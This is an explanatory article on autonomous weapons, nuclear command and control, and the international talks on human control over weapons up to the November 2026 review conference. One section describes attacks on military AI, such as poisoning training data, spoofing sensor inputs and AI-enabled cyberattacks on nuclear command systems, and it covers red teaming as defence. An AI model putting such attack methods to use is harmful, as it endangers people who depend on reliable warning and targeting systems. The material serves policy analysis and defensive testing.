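# Military AI, Autonomous Weapons and the Security Testing of Nuclear Command Systems

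## What autonomous weapons and nuclear command systems are

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the people, procedures and equipment that warn a government of nuclear attack, inform its leaders and carry their orders to the forces. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) to build weapons that need less human direction, and the people who run nuclear command systems have to test those systems against attackers who also use AI.

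In the United States, weapon autonomy is getting an organisation of its own. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to pull military drone operations together, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Two months later the officials in charge issued an internal memo with near-term deadlines for setting it up, as Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025.)

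A battlefield drone and a missile-warning network are very different machines, but both raise the question of human control. Making a weapon more autonomous moves a decision from a person to a machine. In nuclear command, a person still makes the decision but depends on machines for nearly all the information behind it and for transmitting the order. A leader who responds to a false warning is in control only formally. An attacker or the defender's own software could cause such a warning. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI in and around these systems may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders.

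### The steps of an attack

US forces handle an unplanned target in six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)* describes this sequence, nicknamed the "kill chain", and the Department of Defense's (2018) joint targeting doctrine uses the same vocabulary. Finding means detecting a possible target, and fixing means establishing where and what it is. Tracking means keeping its position up to date as it moves. At the target step, somebody decides whether to strike it and with which weapon. Engaging is the strike, and assessing is working out afterwards whether it succeeded.

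These are separate jobs that can occupy several people. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a strike in Ukraine with one small first-person-view drone takes three to six people: a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer for the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage.

Software can do one of these jobs while people do the rest. CSIS found that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the law and policy journal Just Security. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, an armed drone that can wait in the air before diving into its target, and its software can steer the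 final approach. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, reported from documents seen by Bloomberg that the Pentagon approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026 that allows more use of AI in designating targets. AI is also moving into assessment. According to Just Security, it has been automating or advising on work both before and after firing in the war in Iran.

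The definitions depend on whether a person chooses the target. A heavily automated weapon may still leave that choice to a person, while a much cruder one does not.

### Autonomous, semi-autonomous and supervised weapons

No international forum has an agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on the subject. Much of the discussion draws on the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which defines a weapon as autonomous if, after activation, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive.

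A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The weapon may still acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the selected ones, time the shot and guide itself on the final approach. It remains semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides what to attack.

Much then depends on what counts as a "specific target group". The Department of Defense gives as examples a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A general class of target does not count, nor does a type, such as one model of tank. An operator who sends a weapon after eight particular tanks on a road has selected a target group, but if the weapon is sent after any tank of that model, the selection is left to the weapon.

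Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that let an operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive classes them as autonomous because they need no further input to select targets and fire, although people often describe them as falling between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

Outside the Pentagon, people more often describe a weapon's autonomy by whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. A human in the loop must approve each engagement, a human on the loop can watch and stop the weapon, and a human out of the loop can do neither. The Congressional Research Service matches these terms to semi-autonomous, supervised and fully autonomous weapons respectively, which is useful but imprecise. For example, an operator who selects a formation of eight tanks makes one decision that may lead to eight engagements. That is enough for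 a semi-autonomous weapon, but the operator has not approved each engagement. Both sets of terms describe what a person does or can do. How much judgement the person should exercise is a separate dispute. The US standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment", while many states and campaigners want the stricter "meaningful human control".

### Five test cases

Landmines are a borderline case under the definition of an autonomous weapon. Nobody intervenes between a mine's activation and its explosion, perhaps years later, so on a literal reading the definition might seem to cover it. But a pressure plate responds to a soldier and a cow alike, and it is a stretch to call that selection. The Pentagon does not need to settle the point, because its directive excludes mines altogether. That exclusion is a convenience and does not follow from the definition, because a mine with sensors able to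 tell a tank from a lorry would fit the definition far better and still be excluded.

A warship's close-in defence gun fires at missiles in the last seconds before they hit. In automatic mode, it detects and tracks the incoming object and opens fire without waiting for approval, which would come too late. Because a sailor can shut it off, it is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Navies have used such guns for decades. The directive names no particular gun, but these fit its category of supervised systems that protect a crewed platform against sudden or massed attack by striking "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. The value of the supervision is open to question because the whole engagement lasts seconds, and the sailor can probably prevent the next burst more easily than the present one.

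Whether a homing missile counts as semi-autonomous depends on how the crew uses it. Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch, when the seeker in the nose switches on and detects whatever is in its field of view. The Department of Defense classifies these missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that the only targets in view at that moment are the ones the operator selected. A crew that fires at a known warship in open water meets this condition. If the crew fires the same missile into a crowded strait on a guess, the seeker may lock on to a ship that no operator selected.

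The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition from the early 1990s, detects radar transmissions and attacks their source. Just Security calls it "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, but the definition's wording on target groups supports a firmer answer for the Harpy's typical use. An operator who launches it to patrol for enemy radars has chosen a class of target rather than a specific target group, so the weapon makes the selection. If launched against one radar whose position the operator already knows, it could count as semi-autonomous. The Harpy also shows that autonomy does not require modern AI, since a weapon can select targets by matching radio signals against a list.

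Drones that complete an attack after losing their radio link are the hardest case to classify, and the war in Ukraine has made them common. CSIS calls the link the shared weakness of today's unmanned systems, since jamming, terrain or distance can cut it and leave the drone useless. The obvious remedy is software that completes the attack without the link. Whether this makes the drone an autonomous weapon depends on what the operator did before the link failed. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 were semi-autonomous because, although they could pursue a target without a connection, an operator had already selected that target and piloted the munition up to the final dive.

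In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's raid on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. The drones could then correct their course without a signal and use computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. These drones also count as semi-autonomous if the aircraft on an airfield form a discrete group, which seems a reasonable assumption. Russia's V2U drone appears to go further. Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack targets without any operator involvement. How far it does so in combat is unclear. CSIS says in one passage that Russia has come closest to full autonomy, which "no one has fielded", and in another that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems.

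A target selection that was sound when the operator made it can become outdated before the weapon strikes. Just Security describes a hypothetical drone swarm launched at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for tanks one by one, it is doubtful that they are still attacking the group the commander approved, and the directive's text does not settle the question.

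Policy can also place a weapon in a lower category of autonomy than its engineering would allow. Anduril has marketed the Altius as a drone that can fly a whole mission with an operator on the loop, supervising it. But the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each target, which puts a human in the loop. An outsider examining the wreckage could not tell which rule had applied. This difficulty underlies the long dispute over the Turkish Kargu-2, which a 2021 United Nations report described as attacking convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection to its operators. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous, but the manufacturer disputes this.

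All these cases place the autonomy in the aircraft or munition itself. CSIS argues that it is increasingly in the software that merges sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many weapons at once, and that the definition should cover any software agent able to select and engage targets. That is a reasonable extension of the directive's test, which depends on what a system does rather than its physical form. But the proposal also covers any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". A program that ranks intelligence reports could meet that description even if a person makes every decision to strike, so the definition would no longer distinguish systems that select and engage targets themselves from those that only inform human decisions.

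### Nuclear command, control and communications

NC3 does much more than pass on launch orders. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) lists five functions that the Pentagon assigns to it. Situation monitoring gathers and assesses information about friendly and hostile forces. Planning prepares and revises the options for using nuclear weapons. Decision-making covers the consultation when a leader considers using or moving them. Force direction carries out decisions to execute, halt or disable, and force management keeps crews trained, weapons maintained and both ready.

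The equipment is correspondingly scattered, with some estimates giving about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3. Cortino and Murphy write "over 250", citing an earlier edition of that primer among their sources, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* has "over 200", so the figure is best taken as an order of magnitude. The equipment includes warning satellites and radars, the centres that interpret their data, fixed and airborne command posts, and the telephone lines, undersea cables, radios and satellites that connect them. It grew one programme at a time, without an overall design, from a line of Arctic radars built in the 1950s to spot Soviet bombers. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of sustaining and modernising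 it at $154 billion for 2025 to 2034. The newer parts rely more on internet-like networks, which give an attacker more ways in.

The nuclear command system must be able, under any conditions, to carry out a president's order to launch, but it must never allow a launch or detonation by accident or without the president's authority. These requirements conflict because each added barrier against unauthorised use might malfunction and block a genuine order.

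In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. If sensors indicate an attack, the president joins an emergency conference with the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military leaders, who describe the threat and the options. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can choose from prepared war plans, which are reportedly carried in the satchel called the "football", or ask for an alternative if time allows. The president confirms their identity with codes from a card they carry. The order then goes to the Pentagon and to US Strategic Command, which implements it. The president does not need the agreement of Congress or the military, and neither can overrule the order. Officers must follow legal orders, and doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

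Missiles from Russian territory could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that, after allowing for the mechanical steps, a president who wanted to launch before the attack landed would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. A president may also wait, since submarines might survive a first strike and bombers can leave their bases early. But the United States received false warnings several times during the Cold War, and nobody can check a warning by hand in ten minutes.

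The main technical safeguard is a rule that missile warnings must draw on two independent sources that use different physical principles, so that a fault in one should not appear in the other. The sources are typically infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a launch, and radars, which track the missile afterwards. The rule offers less protection against faults in the software that merges the two streams into one assessment.

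### Two meanings of "adversarial AI"

Writers on military security use "adversarial AI" to mean two things. One is an AI-enabled attack, in which the attacker uses AI, for example, to find software flaws faster or produce convincing false messages. The target may contain no AI, so even a command post with 1980s equipment could be attacked this way. Cortino and Murphy warn that AI-enabled cyberattacks could harass parts of NC3 in ways that look like an attempt to disable it, and that the wrong country might be blamed.

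The other is an attack on an AI component, which tries to make the defender's AI err by corrupting its training data or the inputs it receives. The attacker may not need AI to do this. An image classifier can mistake a plywood decoy for a missile launcher, for example. The Department of Defense means this kind of attack when it requires AI in weapons to withstand "adversarial attacks and spoofing". The concern already applies to nuclear command, where simpler forms of AI are in use in areas that include early-warning sensors, according to the Federation of American Scientists. An attacker can also combine the two, such as by using one model to find inputs that will fool another.

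To find both kinds of weakness before an enemy does, defenders use a red team, an authorised group that plays the attacker. The team works within limits agreed beforehand and reports any weaknesses to the system's owner, who can then fix them. The term "AI red team" is ambiguous in the same way as "adversarial AI". It can mean people who use AI tools to break into a network, or people who try to make an AI model fail. Evidence that a defence works against one kind of team is not evidence that it works against the other.

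## Competing standards for human control over weapons

Diplomats in Geneva have argued for more than a decade over how much people must know and decide before an autonomous weapon's attack can be attributed to them. The two rival standards, "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "meaningful human control", have different origins and permit different weapons.

### Where the two phrases come from

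The American phrase dates from November 2012, when the Department of Defense issued the first version of Directive 3000.09. Under it, designers must build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, US diplomats wrote that "appropriate" is a flexible term because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of fighting and even the functions of one weapon. They added that judgement does not require manual control. They want humans involved in the broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

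Article 36, a British advocacy group, coined the term "meaningful human control" in 2013. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes started from the premises that a machine applying force with no human control at all is unacceptable, and that a person who presses a fire button because a computer prompts it, with no real awareness of the situation, is not in control in any substantive sense. From these premises, the group concluded that control requires predictable and reliable technology, accurate information about the target and its surroundings, enough time to think and intervene, and someone who is accountable for the result. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, told the Geneva talks in March that users' functional understanding of a weapon is a key part of meaningful human control.

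Both standards allow a homing missile fired at a known warship, and most supporters of either would allow a ship's defensive gun. They differ on weapons that search for targets. The American standard requires "appropriate" human judgement but sets no minimum, so it permits a weapon that hunts a class of targets over a wide area for days if officials think the commander's judgement at the outset was enough. It also permits weapons that select people as targets. Meaningful human control rules out the long search because the user cannot know what the weapon will encounter, and most supporters of that standard also want to ban the targeting of people.

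The opposite case is hard to find. The nearest example is procedural, since Pentagon policy can hold back an autonomous weapon that senior officials have not yet approved, even if a commander would control it perfectly well.

"Meaningful" is no more exact than "appropriate", though. Its supporters want people to understand, direct and answer for each use of force, but they differ on what counts as one use. If every strike is a separate use, the standard forbids the ship's gun and much else that few states would give up. If a launch is one use however many strikes follow, the standard's strictness depends on how large a launch may be.

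### Responsiveness and traceability

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), gives the fullest philosophical account of meaningful human control. It sets aside the question of who presses which button and draws instead on the debate about free will. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza had argued that people control an action when the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends this idea from a single mind to a whole system of people, rules and machines, and sets two conditions for control.

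One requirement, called tracking, is that the system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. This depends partly on what the system would have done if the circumstances had been different. If it would still have fired with a bus full of refugees beside the target, it was not responding to the moral reason to spare them, even if there was no bus that day and the strike was lawful. The "system" here includes the commander and the rules of engagement, and any part of it can do the responding. Software need not recognise a refugee if the commander has picked a place that refugees cannot reach. It is not enough for the weapon to follow its operator's wishes, since a machine that carries out a massacre on request responds to the wrong reasons.

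The other condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be able to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly blame them for those effects. This understanding can come before the harm. A drunk driver controls very little at the moment of a crash, but we trace the crash back to a sober decision to drink and then drive. Tracing can fail even when many competent people take part. If only the programmer knows how the software errs and only the commander knows the battlefield, no one may be in a position to understand what the weapon will do there.

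This account is difficult for engineers to apply. To show that a weapon tracks reasons, they must show what it would do in situations that have not occurred, and tests can cover only a few of those. People may also disagree about which reasons are relevant. A military lawyer may list only those that the law of war recognises, and someone else may add mercy. But the account does make clear that a person can control a weapon without a live link to it, and that being able to operate its switch does not guarantee control.

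### A swarm released for one hour

Suppose a commander sends twelve drones over a square of desert, five kilometres on each side. For one hour they search for main battle tanks and attack any they find, without anyone approving individual strikes. When the hour ends, they disarm themselves and land. The square contains an enemy tank battalion and no civilians, and the commander knows from trials that the recognition software rarely mistakes anything else for a tank.

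These drones are autonomous by the Pentagon's definition because the commander has named only a class of target. The expert group in Geneva sets the same threshold for autonomy. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates so in September 2026, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

The attack is probably acceptable under the American standard, because the commander has made an informed decision about where, when and against what to use force. It fails the strict reading of meaningful human control, since no person considered each tank. It probably passes the looser reading, which treats the launch as the use of force. Even so, a tank crew might surrender within the hour, which would be a relevant reason not to attack, and software that looks for the shape of a tank will not respond to a white flag. Defenders of the swarm can fairly point out that an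 artillery shell will not respond either, but a shell is in the air for about a minute, whereas the drones are there for an hour.

The area the commander has to watch grows quickly with the drones' flight time. A vehicle averaging 40 kilometres an hour can travel 3.3 kilometres in five minutes and 40 kilometres in an hour. To be sure of what might enter the square before the drones come down, the commander has to know about everything within that distance of it. If *s* is the side of the square and *r* is the distance a vehicle can travel, the area to be watched is *s*² + 4*sr* + π*r*². For a search area of 25 square kilometres, that comes to about 127 square kilometres for a five-minute flight and about 5,850 for an hour, assuming vehicles can approach from any direction. Over a week, no commander could know enough, except perhaps at sea or in a very empty desert.

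Enlarging the square more obviously reduces how much the commander knows about what is inside it. At fifty kilometres a side, it covers 2,500 square kilometres and may well include villages. The maximum number of strikes remains twelve, because each drone can attack only once. Limits on area and on the number of engagements therefore restrict different things, and a careful rule would need both.

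Changing the target class can undo the commander's control even if the area and time stay the same. A tank is a military object whoever is driving it, but a lorry is one only if an army is using it, and software that recognises lorries cannot determine how they are being used. The difficulty is worse with people, because a man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer, or a soldier who has just surrendered, and the law protects the last two.

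The risk to civilians also depends on how many of them are in the area. If the software mistakes one ordinary vehicle in a thousand for a tank, the flaw is harmless in the empty desert. Over a border crossing that 3,000 vehicles use in an hour, it will produce three false identifications on average. If only two tanks are present, most of the attacks will probably hit civilians, even though the software's error rate has not changed. The law of war also forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military gain. A commander can weigh the two before launch only if the number of civilians will stay roughly the same.

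American lawyers would refuse some of these variations too, since the law of war binds US forces whatever the directive requires. But they would decide case by case, and another government applying the same words might refuse later or not at all. Most advocates of meaningful human control want the limits on time, area and target fixed in advance and the same for everyone, so in practice much of the dispute is about who sets the limits and when.

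Something close to the swarm has already been used in war. According to the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously* (2026), which summarises an opinion article by its researcher León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, ten autonomous drones struck a field near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, about two years ago and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that AI identified the targets within a selected area: "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If that is accurate, human reasons determined which field was attacked but very little of what happened next. The attack could still meet the American standard of appropriate judgement if the attackers had good grounds to believe that only enemy soldiers were there. Most campaigners would say it is the kind of attack they want to outlaw.

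### Approving a strike and setting its limits

Requiring a person to approve every strike can be a poor remedy. An operator's screen might show twenty suggested targets a minute, each with a box around a vehicle and a confidence score. She would be "in the loop" for every shot but have only three seconds to consider each one.

If one of the boxes contains a tractor, and the image is too poor to tell it from a tank or she has no time to look, she will approve it like the others. Her presence has not made the system any more responsive to the reason against that strike. Tracing may also fail if nobody has told her which objects the software tends to confuse. Her click still puts a name in the log, which an investigator may later treat as evidence of a decision she had no real chance to make. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt,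 makes the problem worse.

The commander of the desert swarm did not approve any of the strikes, but his reasons guided the whole attack. He chose the place because it was empty, the hour because he could vouch for it, and tanks because they are military by nature. If a road had run through the square, he would have chosen differently. This is control in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense, and commanders have long controlled artillery in the same way.

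Limits set in advance provide control only as long as the forecast behind them holds. If ambulances unexpectedly enter the target area after twenty minutes, the drones will continue as before, and a commander who cannot recall them must rely on the software to tell an ambulance from a tank. The limits must also be built into the weapon rather than only written into a plan. Human approval is a valuable safeguard when the person has several minutes, a separate source of information and the authority to refuse. A sensible rule would require whichever method allows the attack to be adjusted to what might go wrong, and both methods where civilians are near.

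### The draft treaty text

The main forum for turning any of these standards into law is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose separate protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Members have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). This mandate let the experts draft text but not negotiate a treaty.

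The GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The phrase combines the two standards, taking "appropriate" and "judgement" from the American one and "control" from the other. The draft then listed measures that closely fit the swarm. States should limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements. They should confine the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, ensure that people can deactivate them in time or that they disable themselves, and prevent them from significantly changing their own missions without human intervention. A human should assess the legal obligations. The draft did not require a person to approve each strike.

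The draft used "should" for most of those measures. Its prohibitions were firmer and covered any use of these weapons where people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law of war requires.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the law of war, wants binding rules in two tiers. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. It would regulate the rest, and its August 2026 treaty proposal would let them attack only objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). Since 2021 it has also argued for limits on duration, area and scale, for human supervision, and for keeping such weapons away from places where civilians are present.

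The proposal would allow the swarm to attack tanks in an empty desert for an hour. It would rule out lorries and the border crossing, and ban outright a swarm that hunts infantry. These rules are clear, but they also forbid some attacks that would be lawful with other weapons. For example, an enemy headquarters in a former school is a legitimate target for a guided bomb, but the proposal would bar an autonomous drone from attacking it because the building is military only by use. Those who think autonomous weapons may be more accurate than the alternatives consider this perverse.

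In a separate paper for the experts' last session, the ICRC (2026) listed the parts of the draft it most wanted to keep. They included the ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects, the requirement for human judgement and control, along with its practical measures, and a paragraph requiring predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability.

Several of these provisions were removed on the last day of the session in early September 2026, when US and Russian diplomats had the text heavily revised, according to 谭 (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a summary by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua of a Washington Post investigation. The deleted provisions required systems to work predictably and reliably, users to take ethics into account, and a human to review AI-identified targets before a strike. The meeting was closed to civil society observers, and the cameras were off. The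 US and Russian delegations each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) gives the same account from the same newspaper, so the two summaries amount to one source. But the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, shows Brazil's delegate complaining openly that reliability, predictability and traceability had been removed and the prohibitions weakened. Austria's delegate said important paragraphs had been deleted at the last minute.

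The report the experts adopted on 4 September refers to "control and human judgment". In this word order, "human" modifies only "judgment", and Italy's delegate said people exercise the control directly or indirectly. Turkey stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant human control in every phase of a weapon's use. The text therefore includes both camps' terms without adopting either camp's standard.

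The experts did agree on a definition, after years of failing to. Like the Pentagon's, it is based on selecting and engaging targets without intervention by an operator, but it covers any combination of weapons and technological components "capable of" doing so with lethal results. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), an analysis by Aurel Sari for EJIL: Talk!, points out how broad this may be. Earlier drafts covered only "functionally integrated" components. The new wording requires only that the components operate together, and the test is what they are capable of. A sensor that might one day feed a network containing an autonomous weapon could then count as part of a weapon system and need its own legal review. In den Bosch told delegates that the meaning had not changed, but Sari doubts it.

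Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report understated the progress made but gave states enough to begin negotiating. That seems right about the definition and the structure, but the experts had left the hardest part of the work on human control undone.

### What governments want

The United States objects to making human control a legal test, though not to the practice itself. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, its delegates argued at an earlier session that "human control" is a new term which the law of war does not require and which states interpret differently. They opposed combining judgement and control "in a single package", because a single vague standard would leave more room for differing interpretations. They would rather spell out what existing law requires and which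 measures help to meet those requirements. This argument has merit, as the two readings of "each use of force" show. But the more specific measures were also among those removed in September, reportedly with American help.

Russia's diplomats told the September meeting that human control is an important means of complying with the law, and that states should decide its forms and methods for themselves. They see no convincing case for new restrictions and expect autonomous weapons to reduce the harm of war. A standard that each state defines for itself rules out very little, so Russia can accept the campaigners' language while giving up almost nothing.

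China told the same meeting that it supports the continuous development of rules within the convention and wants a mandate that all can accept. Its most specific proposal is in an earlier paper, from 2018, which described the weapons it had in mind by five features: they are lethal, free of human control throughout the task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in effect, and able to learn beyond what people expect of them. A ban on weapons with all five features would cover almost nothing an army would want to buy. It would not cover the one-hour swarm, for example, because the swarm shuts down at a set time.

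India considers the convention the right forum because the major military powers belong to it. It wants the experts to have enough time to continue deliberating, and to spend part of that time comparing how states put the agreed elements into practice. Its delegate warned against stigmatising the technology and creating parallel rules in other forums.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Mexico regretted that the September text did not define human judgement and control more clearly, and Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply them. Support for negotiations has grown. Automated Decision Research counted 42 states behind a joint statement in September 2025 that called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, and more than 70 a year later. In November, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally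 binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number of states supporting a treaty at 98. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes those 98 more cautiously, as states "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so its votes show the balance of opinion without binding anyone. It passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it and China abstained. A second resolution passed a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, including India. The United States voted for both resolutions but against a third, which the assembly's disarmament committee approved in November 2025 by 156 to 5.

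The United States also reversed its position on a separate resolution about military AI in general. It supported a similar resolution in 2024 but joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in voting no in 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The US delegation said the 2025 text risked starting global governance of military AI.

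### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's members held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. These conferences take place about every five years, and this one could have opened treaty negotiations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but In den Bosch conceded in March that states could not realistically meet that date, ThePrint reported.

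A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, describes how the proposal was weakened over the following days. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the operative words in square brackets, which mark disagreement, and added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At two in the morning, the draft still had states negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both that phrase and the word "negotiate", and its head of delegation was said to have no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced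 "negotiate" and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

The conference decided that the expert group will spend 2027 and 2028 developing an instrument by consensus. States will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward", JURIST reported. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for meaningful human control.

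Løvold calls the result a non-committal process, which is a little harsh, because the 2023 mandate was for elements of an instrument and the new one is for the instrument itself. The experts now have to produce a document that states could adopt. But the new mandate does not require them to restore the limits on time, area and targets that were dropped from the September text, and the United States or Russia can veto any attempt to do so.

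Løvold concludes that states which want binding rules must now seek them outside the convention. Governments have done this before, agreeing bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008 after talks inside the convention had stalled. The United States, Russia, China and India have joined neither ban. In September, Singapore's delegate said that a treaty without the states most able to build these weapons would "hardly be considered effective". South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but warned against leaving the convention, for fear of splitting the talks. A treaty made elsewhere could adopt meaningful human control in full, with the ICRC's limits attached, but at first it would probably bind mainly the countries least likely to use these weapons.

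## What US policy requires of autonomous weapons

US policy allows autonomous weapons and regulates how the armed forces develop and use them. The main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which is meant to reduce the chance and consequences of "unintended engagements". The Department of Defense defines these as the use of force that harms people or objects commanders did not intend to attack, including harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war or the commander's intent allows.

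The directive is an internal policy, not a law, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without asking Congress.

### Rules for every weapon with some autonomy

Many of the requirements apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. A weapon must allow appropriate human judgement and complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The directive sets no maximum time or area, so the one-hour desert swarm would meet this requirement, as would a swarm that searched a whole province for a week if the commander intended it.

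The armed forces must test each weapon under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and use countermeasures. Testers must look for emergent behaviour, meaning actions nobody designed the system to take, and must repeatedly test its resistance to cyberattack. If the weapon contains AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data, for example if an enemy begins to disguise its tanks. Testing continues after the weapon enters service, because a software update can damage existing safety features.

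The directive sets no numerical thresholds for risk or reliability, though the Pentagon's research chief is supposed to oversee the setting of minimum ones. It requires the armed forces to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean never engaging a target. Some qualification is necessary because no usable weapon is free of risk, but this one leaves officials to decide what is acceptable.

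The rules also depend on having people to enforce them. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding for its office of operational testing by two-thirds. The directive also requires AI in weapons to follow the department's principles for responsible AI. A congressional watchdog found that Pentagon projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines, according to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. That finding does not show that any weapon skipped a review the directive requires.

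### Which weapons need senior approval

Autonomous weapons need two additional approvals unless they fall into an exempt class. Before formal development, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must all approve the weapon. Before the weapon is fielded, or made available for operational use, it needs approval from the same officials, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. A working group of lawyers, testers, engineers and military staff supports these officials.

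Four classes are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms or occupied installations against sudden or massed attack, and that engage only materiel;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging only materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, as a jammer might.

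Suppose the Navy wants a new close-in gun for its destroyers that selects its own targets in automatic mode. Programme officials would first find that the gun is not purely semi-autonomous, because of that mode, and that no earlier senior approval covers it, because it is a new design. They would then find that it needs no senior review, because it is an operator-supervised weapon that defends a crewed ship by firing at materiel. They should record that finding before formal development and again before fielding. The gun must still pass its tests and a legal review, and the Navy must certify that its operators are trained.

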